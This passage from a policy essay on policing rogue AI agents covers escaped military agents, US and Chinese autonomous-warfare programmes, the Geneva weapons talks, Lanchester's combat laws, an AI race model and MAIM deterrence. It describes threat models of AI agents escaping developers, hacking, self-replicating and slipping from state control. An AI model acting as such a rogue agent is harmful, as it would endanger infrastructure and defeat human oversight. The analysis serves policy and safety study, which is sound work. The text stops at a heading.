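Deterrence can therefore fail even against a rogue agent that can understand a threat. It might still work in special cases. Vermeer excludes deterrence and persuasion from the study but calls them likely to be critical in countering various kinds of rogue AI. But defenders would need to know what the agent wanted and have a way to talk to it, and it would be unwise to count on either. Generous and colleagues recommend studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection, keeping defensive methods out of the public texts that AI systems learn from, and preparing dedicated response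 teams in advance.

### The defenders' lead

Policing works better if defenders get new abilities before criminals do. The companies with the best models usually find out first that AI can do something dangerous, such as discovering serious flaws in widely used software. They can then help others fix those flaws before similar models become widely available. Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding vulnerabilities at least as soon as attackers do and patching them.

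The size of the lead depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At the end of 2026, the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Leading companies also have stronger internal models, which gives them a little more time. In 2025, Generous and colleagues thought that open models were not far behind, and warned that the United States cannot control what other countries release.

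A few months may be enough to patch a popular web browser, but not to replace the old software in every hospital and water company. Faster AI progress doesn't solve this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead could handle tasks four times as long. That would give the defenders much better tools than the attackers have, but hospitals and water companies would still have only eight months to replace their software.

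The lead also depends on dangerous abilities spreading from the best developers to everyone else. An agent that escapes from one of those developers starts with the most advanced abilities available, as the July break-in suggests. The developer might still outmatch the agent, because it would have the same model and far more computing power, but there would be no lead time to prepare.

A rival state at the frontier doesn't have to wait for abilities to spread either, because it can train its own models. It might also be ahead of the defenders, and if it keeps its models secret, other governments learn about a new ability only when somebody uses it. Defenders can use a lead over a criminal group to repair weaknesses, but a state may see the same lead as a threat. Generous and colleagues worry that a gap of several months could give one side a massive advantage and tempt others to attack that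 side's AI infrastructure.

Governments can also decide who has access to the leading AI models. In 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this effectively disabled the models for every customer. Such an order may keep dangerous models from an enemy, but it also prevents foreign companies from using them to secure their networks. A rogue agent could then use the computers those companies failed to secure.

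### When a state is behind the agent, or seems to be

A rogue agent would be much harder to police if a state sheltered it. A corrupt or hostile government could protect the computers it runs on in return for money or technology. Armed groups in Myanmar have protected online scam centres on similar terms. Foreign police could trace the agent to a building but be unable to enter it. Their governments could put pressure on the host instead, which might work well against a weak state that wants trade and loans. If the host were a nuclear power, the case would look like any other dispute with a holdout state.

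Governments might also not know which kind of opponent they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises run at RAND with current and former US officials and policy analysts. In the scenario, participants first heard about a huge cyberattack, carried out through vehicles, drones and infrastructure, that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible until a week later, when participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading around the world.

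Participants wanted different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first few days could undermine the right response.

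The exercises show only what some Americans said they would do in a two-hour game. But the dilemma seems real. Participants found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have entered. A services-based defence could begin with those while investigators looked for the cause.

A state could exploit this uncertainty by releasing an agent and saying that it had escaped. Generous and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, expect AI to make some attacks very hard to trace. Private contractors could add to the confusion. A US government memo on a new public-private programme for cyber operations does not rule out the use of AI agents, according to a 2026 article in Just Security. Other governments could hold a state responsible for any agent that came from its military or contractors,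 whether or not the release was deliberate. That would make false claims of escape less useful, but it would also give governments a reason to hide real accidents.

An escaped military agent might have a major military's hacking skills and, like a rogue actor, not be subject to the threats that restrain a government. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states will inevitably develop fully autonomous agents for cyber operations, and that too few people have considered what happens if a state loses control of one. Even older cyberweapons, which could not plan, have spread well beyond their targets. NotPetya, malware that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide.

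If an AI agent built by a military went rogue, that military would know most about how to stop it, but sharing the knowledge would expose a secret weapon and perhaps the operation it was meant for. Rivals would have to decide whether to believe the military's warning and whether to let it into their networks to help. So an exemption that let major powers keep such agents would also make rogue agents harder to police, because some of the most capable ones could come from the exempt programmes.

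## American and Chinese programmes for autonomous forces

A state can build autonomous forces openly, because no treaty limits autonomous agents. The United States is creating a military command for such forces and has published a target date for it. China discloses much less but seems to be moving in the same direction. If a services-based defence introduced limits on autonomous agents, it would have to either stop these programmes or tolerate them.

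### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. He said it would have "service-like authorities", as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. This probably means it could buy equipment and develop its own forces, somewhat as the Army and Navy do. Hegseth concluded from the war in Ukraine that no single type of drone wins, and that an army needs a system for adapting quickly. He wants soldiers to work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and front-line units to have more say over spending.

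A new command of this type needs a law from Congress. Hegseth set up a temporary team called Project Agincourt to prepare the way, under Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. On 30 November they sent senior officials a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It sets these deadlines:

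- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- **7 January 2027:** send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

West and Strasiser added that if Congress doesn't pass a law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Congress may therefore be less of an obstacle than the legal requirement suggests.

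Each service will also set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary ordered a new Army command for autonomous systems. Its priorities for the year include combat vehicles, resupply boats, machines that breach obstacles, and surveillance and targeting systems, as Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*.

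The funding is less certain. Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). He hopes to get it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some spending bills by a simple majority. The command's start-up money depends on the same procedure, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the bill might not pass.

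The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the military, so Hegseth's request equals about 5 per cent of the main defence bill. The committee also wants to add $92 billion in areas that include drones, defences against drones, munitions, missile defence and shipbuilding, so not all of that sum is spending on autonomy.

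Deliveries can also differ from announced totals. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

### What China has disclosed

China has published nothing as specific as the American memo, so outsiders rely on doctrine, displays of equipment and diplomatic papers. The Chinese government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese officers write of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps with everything from reconnaissance to command. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI is also central to the latest five-year plan.

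The People's Liberation Army, China's military, showed some of the results at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, including uncrewed combat aircraft, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged ground robots. Later that year its air force released footage of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter.

These displays show that the machines exist and that at least one of them flies with crewed aircraft, but not how many China has, how much a human operator controls them in flight, or what they would do if jamming cut their radio links. Some of the vehicles on parade may have been prototypes.

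China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for autonomous systems. It has not published a counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version of that directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve each strike.

Outsiders therefore know much more about how the American programme is organised than about the Chinese one. The difference is smaller for software, which both militaries keep secret. An American planner who can't find out what a Chinese drone does on its own may assume the worst, and so may a Chinese planner who has read Hegseth's speech. Such assumptions can start a security dilemma even if both sides are buying fairly simple machines.

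### Bounded weapons and agents that plan

Despite its name, the Autonomous Warfare Command will mostly work on cheap uncrewed machines. West and Strasiser describe its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means using cheap drones to destroy far more expensive targets.

Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, classify such machines by their autonomy and agency. They define autonomy as the power to act and decide independently, which a system can have without being agentic. Agency is the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision.

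A drone that finds and hits a tank without human approval is autonomous in their sense, but it has very little agency. Its task is also bounded, because someone set the area and the type of target, and the task ends when the drone strikes. Such a weapon can still kill people whom no human chose to kill, and a rule against autonomous agents would not necessarily cover it.

Both countries have also experimented with systems closer to real agents. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 included Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In 2024, researchers at a Chinese military college described an "AI commander", kept in the laboratory, that ran simulated campaigns without human help.

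| System | Task | Bounded or agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US Army resupply boats and breaching machines | Deliver supplies or clear a path that a commander has chosen | Bounded |
| US targeting software | Suggest targets to officers | Bounded |
| Attack drones that select targets | Search a set area for a set type of target and strike it | Bounded, even when nobody approves the strike |
| GJ-11 and other large Chinese uncrewed craft | Carry out missions that commanders assign | Probably bounded, but the software is secret |
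| Agent Network (US) | Help plan campaigns and carry out strikes | Meant to include agents; how much they may decide alone is not public |
| AI commander (China) | Plan and run a simulated campaign | Agent, in simulation only |

Most of what either country is known to be buying is therefore bounded, which supports Drexler's view that a military can get what it wants from AI services. But a government could still put one planning agent in charge of thousands of bounded drones.

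Human approval can also become a formality without any change to the software. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If an officer spent one minute on each decision, this would take about 17 officers working without a break. A military could easily provide that many, and a minute may be enough for some targets. With two officers, each decision would get about seven seconds, and the software would in effect be choosing the targets.

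### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Their review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was their best chance so far to start negotiating binding rules.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The committee chair's draft called for a protocol, a binding addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft within a year.

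*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty and freely blames the two powers, but the account follows the changes in the text closely. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the important parts of the draft were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Supporters then gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by about 3:30 they had been removed.

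The decision of 21 November asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. States have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but acknowledged that others might take a more pessimistic view.

The three largest military powers took different positions on a new protocol. Russia led the objections, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States did not want to be bound and had suggested taking five years, though diplomats told The Guardian that its delegates were at least looking for a compromise. China was among the countries that expressed support for a protocol or willingness to have one. Britain, France, Germany and Japan also preferred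 a non-binding agreement, so reluctance is not confined to America's rivals or the largest powers.

China's position may require it to give up little. In a 2022 paper for these talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon needed all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that a competent military would want. China would put weapons that stay under human control in a separate, acceptable class.

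Even a strong protocol would only partly overlap with a limit on autonomous agents. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. They could lead to a ban on some bounded drones without restricting an AI agent that plans campaigns or breaks into computer networks, since such an agent may not count as a weapon.

### Policing a major military

If a treaty did forbid military agents, and in late 2027 a group of countries suspected the United States and China of breaking it, they would first need inspectors, which the Geneva convention does not provide. The UN Security Council could order most countries to admit inspectors, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such an order, so foreign inspectors could enter an American or Chinese base only if the host government agreed.

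In the United States, Congress can deny the military money, question officials under oath and forbid a programme by law. But the Senate committee responsible for defence spending is asking for more drones. In China, the Communist Party controls the military directly, and no independent body can cut off its funds.

Suspicious countries could see quite a lot of hardware from outside. Satellites can watch airfields, shipyards, drone factories and data centres, although small drones are easy to make and store indoors. Inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has, and perhaps how many large aircraft.

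Software is far harder to see, because a new program can let a remotely piloted drone select its own targets without any change to the aircraft. A trained AI model fits on a few disks. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but running one takes much less computing power, and the small models that guide drones can run on a chip on board. Watching data centres might therefore reveal that a country was training a large model, but not what it later put into its weapons.

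Foreign intelligence agencies could look for indirect signs, such as a drone that keeps attacking after jammers have cut its radio link. No distant pilot could be steering that drone, but it might be following a fixed program rather than planning. Inspectors allowed onto a base could examine the code, but the host could install a different version after they left. Inspectors would need continuing access to computers in active military use, which is the access a military most wants to deny foreigners.

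If either government refused, the other countries could impose sanctions. Restrictions on chips are the closest existing example. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Yet the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Export controls may slow a holdout considerably, but they don't give anyone the power to inspect it, and they encourage it to become independent of its suppliers. It's also hard to imagine who would impose similar controls on the United States.

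Using force against either the United States or China would mean war with a nuclear power. Even without nuclear weapons, if both countries held out, the rest of the world could outspend them by only about four to three, because the two together produce more than two-fifths of the world's output. That advantage would also require Russia to side with the inspectors.

The larger difficulty is that the services-based defence depends on the United States and China. They have most of the leading AI companies and data centres, and other states could hardly build a strong defence against rogue agents without them. Rogue agents can be policed because the major powers can act together against them. If the suspect is one of those powers, most of the capacity for enforcement is either unavailable or belongs to a country with a stake in the outcome.

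### How firmly the two powers are holding out

Both governments have said that they do not want machines to make their most important military decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan compares this with the Chinese account of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

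The 2024 commitment appears to stand. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. If his account is accurate, the commitment now covers large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones.

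There is also good reason to believe both leaders mean it, because a leader who hands strategy to a machine gives up power. Lonergan points out that China regards AI as a possible danger to the Party's security. The Party has spent decades making sure that its generals obey it, so it is unlikely to be careless with software it might not be able to control.

But a promise that each side would want to keep anyway doesn't restrict either much. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The word "major" could exclude most drone attacks, and an officer who approves a whole campaign in the morning counts as "involved" in everything the machines do that day. Either government might also drop the promise if it were losing a war.

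Russia was not part of the 2024 agreement. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

In September 2026, the United States and China took the most practical step so far by agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Lonergan considers such arrangements confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to prevent misunderstandings. They include no enforcement or verification and leave each country free to develop whatever it likes.

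The channel could still help if a military lost control of an agent, since a quick warning might stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. This kind of cooperation is easier than mutual limits because it protects both governments from rogue agents without asking either to give up a weapon. In effect, the two powers are beginning to work together on rogue actors while exempting their own forces. They could narrow that exemption by defining what counts as a major military operation and what the human must do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

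## Air combat and drone warfare as tests of bounded AI

A government that gave up autonomous agents would want to know whether it could lose a war to one that kept them. The answer affects how many states would hold out.

No war has yet tested one approach against the other. Trials of AI fighter pilots and the drone war in Ukraine show how well AI does bounded military tasks, but they give little evidence of how well it would plan a whole campaign.

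### AI fighter pilots

In August 2020 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest in simulated dogfights, which are fights between aircraft within sight of each other. Eight teams, from large arms manufacturers to a four-person firm, had spent less than a year training AI programs to fly a simulated F-16. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

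The simulation favoured the AI. Heron's program had perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) noted never happens in real combat. The programs also had no training in safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI programs in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while engineers changed over 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first, then attacked, sometimes from a position of disadvantage. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots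 sat in the X-62A as a precaution but never had to take over.

The flights are good evidence that AI can dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but not that it beats good human pilots there, because officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won.

A dogfight is a bounded task with one opponent and a clear end. DARPA wanted AI to do the manoeuvring while the pilot supervised several aircraft and thought about strategy. Drexler recommends much the same division of labour.

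### Guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine provides evidence on a much larger scale. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones carry out over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

An ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and jamming can break the link just before the drone strikes. AI guidance can steer the drone through the last part of the flight without the link. The best figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that AI guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so units often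 need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures roughly agree. A drone with a 15 per cent chance of success needs about seven attempts on average, and one with a 75 per cent chance needs 1.3. But CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, while its percentages are consistent with anything from 3.5 to eight times. A strike can count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The people interviewed use or sell these drones, so the figures are best treated as informed estimates.

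Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for its Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports this figure for the period up to mid-2024, by which time independent trackers had documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes. Each Lancet costs $30,000–35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Russia has a reason to exaggerate, and military secrecy makes failures hard to count. It is also unclear how much of the success is due to AI. In January 2026, for example, a Lancet destroyed a German-made anti-aircraft gun after a separate reconnaissance drone had supplied the coordinates.

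Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use, said AI can make a military "10,000 times more effective", according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The hit rates don't support a figure anywhere near that.

Even a fourfold improvement has been enough to spread the technology quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. An analyst estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Trench Art reports that AI targeting reached short-range drones on a large scale that year and longer-range ones in 2026. The cheapest guidance module costs $150, according to The Strategist. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than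 10,000 Hornets, drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, against targets inside Russia in three months. Most of those strikes used AI guidance.

AI drones in Ukraine have had clear limits. An earlier Euromaidan Press article, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, reported that they could not yet hit moving trucks. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said drones on both sides had limited machine learning for particular tasks, such as homing in on a target. In Ukraine's first attack without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered dozens of ground robots and drones by remote control.

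By 2026 the Hornet's software could find, track and attack a target by itself, but each Hornet flies one mission and destroys itself at the end. The American Autonomous Warfare Command will mostly work on similarly bounded machines.

The war in Ukraine shows that bounded AI can win fights against weapons without it, but not whether an agent would run a campaign better than human commanders advised by AI. Running a campaign means deciding where to attack next month, how many drones to keep in reserve and when to offer a ceasefire. Rickli and Knappe expect agents to take on more planning and decision-making in what they call "agentic warfare", but in April 2026 they judged many real-world uses still experimental. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

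Fedorov expects robots eventually to do all the fighting. That would not settle the matter either, because human generals could still plan the campaign.

### Whether agents outperform tools

Drexler thinks generals should keep that job. Besides his argument about excellent options, he reasons that handing over decisions at increasingly high levels would bring growing risks and, eventually, only slight benefits.

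In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition will push people towards agents. Gwern is responding to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give people information and leave every action to them. The standard example is Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car.

Part of Gwern's case is that people limit how much AI can speed up a system. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, making everything else instant only doubles its speed. If people take up a fraction *h* of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*. Suppose a military headquarters needs nine hours of staff work and one hour of the commander's time to produce a plan. If AI does the staff work in a minute, the headquarters becomes almost ten times faster, but a rival without a human commander could produce a new plan every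 minute.

Chess challenges Drexler more directly. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, and later players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, however, having a person choose among excellent moves became a weakness, because people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, even by clicking on the wrong square.

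Unlike war, chess has a definition of winning that everyone accepts. A program can't work out from a set of rules how many civilian deaths a government should accept to capture a town. In advanced chess, people mostly prepare the program's openings before the game, which resembles Drexler's idea that leaders can approve a strategy in advance. But they have little to do once the game starts.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to try next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became better than any human only after it played against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

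This last argument is correct if the agent will act as a tool when its owner wants one, but a government considering an agent is worried partly because it may not. Learning by trial and error also does not require an open-ended goal. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its task ends when the game does. Drexler accepts this kind of training for services.

The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Drexler's services can do more than Gwern's tools. A drone that steers itself into a tank is a service in Drexler's sense, though not a tool in Gwern's. The Ukrainian hit rates are therefore good evidence for Gwern's claim that a machine which acts beats one that waits for a person, but they are not evidence against services. The remaining dispute is over how much a military loses by having people make the larger decisions, which nobody has measured.

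Some Chinese military writing suggests that planners there expect human review to put a force at a large disadvantage. Ruzic describes articles by Wang Ronghui in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2023 and 2025 about "dissipative warfare", which aims to wear down an enemy's military, political and economic systems. In Ruzic's reading, the doctrine exploits the time that Western forces spend on human review. This evidence is limited, because newspaper articles may not reflect war plans and Ruzic is arguing for faster American weapons buying. But a state that believes human review is a weakness may hold out even if it is wrong.

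Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

### How far numbers can replace quality

Even if agents fight better, a state without them might compensate by building more machines. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of this trade-off during the First World War. Suppose side A has *A* units, each of which destroys *α* enemy units an hour, and side B has *B* units that each destroy *β*. Their losses are:

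d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

Multiplying the first equation by *αA* and the second by *βB* gives −*αβAB* in both cases. The quantities *αA*² and *βB*² therefore shrink at the same rate, and whichever was larger at the start is still above zero when the other reaches zero. A side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra unit both adds firepower and gives the enemy one more target.

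If agents made each unit 1.5 times better, the other side could match them with 22 per cent more units, since the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22. 150 ordinary units would beat 100 of the better ones and have about 87 left. Units 100 times better would hold off only ten times their number.

The law also shows that rogue actors and holdout states are in different positions. The table assumes that both sides turn resources into units at the same rate. Its last column uses Lanchester's linear law, the version for one-on-one fights, in which a side's strength is proportional to its numbers.

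| Opponent | Outnumbered by | Quality edge needed, square law | Quality edge needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actor with about a thousandth of world resources | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
| State with a fifth of world resources | 4 to 1 | 16 times | 4 times |
| United States and China together, against everyone else | 4 to 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

A rogue agent could be far cleverer than the defenders' systems and still lose a battle of this kind. A holdout state would need a much smaller advantage to win, and a great power facing one equal rival would need hardly any. Better drone guidance alone has produced a larger improvement than the 1.8 in the table, but the defenders would have such guidance too.

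The square law describes real battles only roughly. It assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, that quality stays constant and that nobody sends reinforcements. One-way drones fit it poorly because a drone that destroys itself cannot keep shooting. A fourfold hit rate is worth about four times as many of these drones, whereas under the square law it would be worth only twice as many. Large numbers may also be useless if every drone runs the same software and the enemy finds a flaw in it. The law also does not apply to a pathogen or a nuclear missile, which could devastate a country without first defeating its army.

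It also leaves out strategy, where an agent might help most. Suppose two forces of 100 identical units meet, but one side's planner catches the enemy in two separate groups of 50. The united force beats the first group and has about 87 units left, then beats the second and has about 71. Better planning alone has turned an even fight into a decisive victory. If agents could arrange such battles more often than human commanders with good AI advice, a modest lead in numbers might not be enough for the state using services. Otherwise, that state could rely on building more units.

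### The temptation to cut safety

A state that builds agents also risks losing control of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competitors might trade this kind of risk against the chance of winning. Their model has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
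- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

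Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins in that case, it now faces an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

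More information usually makes things worse. With *μ* set at 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can see how close the second team is and cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no capabilities, including their own, though knowing all of them can be safer than each team knowing only its own when both *μ* and enmity are low.

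In this model, the safety level *s* can represent limits on agents. A state with *s* = 1 uses only services under close human control, and one with *s* = 0 lets its agents act without limits. Dropping all limits raises a state's score by exactly one point, so *μ* measures how much ordinary differences in skill and resources matter compared with having agents. If Drexler is right that agents add little, *μ* is large and states can keep their limits. If Gwern is right that agents add a lot, *μ* is small, and as it approaches zero the only equilibrium is for every state to drop its limits. Two bitter rivals who don't know either side's capability keep full limits only if *μ* is at least 2. The military value of agents therefore largely determines whether states will keep their limits without enforcement.

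The model is probably too pessimistic about established military powers. It has a single race with one winner, whereas a country that comes second in military AI may still have nuclear weapons and time to catch up. It also leaves out binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements, joint projects and building trust as ways to escape the race. On the other hand, they exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, as some governments at war might.

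The result about information concerns knowledge of capability, so it does not necessarily count against inspections, which would mainly need to establish *s*, how tightly a state limits its AI. If a state could prove it was keeping the limits without showing how good its systems were, rivals would have less reason to drop their own limits. This would be difficult in practice, because an inspector who learns how much freedom a military AI has will probably also learn a good deal about what it can do.

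## Deterring states by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

A government that cannot inspect a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their approach for great powers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The plan has a separate policy for terrorists, called nonproliferation.

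Hendrycks mainly wants MAIM to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and build their own successors. MAIM does not cover every autonomous agent. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals have a reason to stop a recursion whether it works or goes wrong. If it works, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can match it, perhaps even enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. If it goes wrong, the state may lose control of its AI and endanger everyone else, including its allies.

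A military that puts an ordinary agent in charge of its drones does not cross this line. MAIM would in effect exempt the great powers' agents of that kind, and the threats would begin only when one of those powers tried to build something far more powerful.

### Steps of escalation

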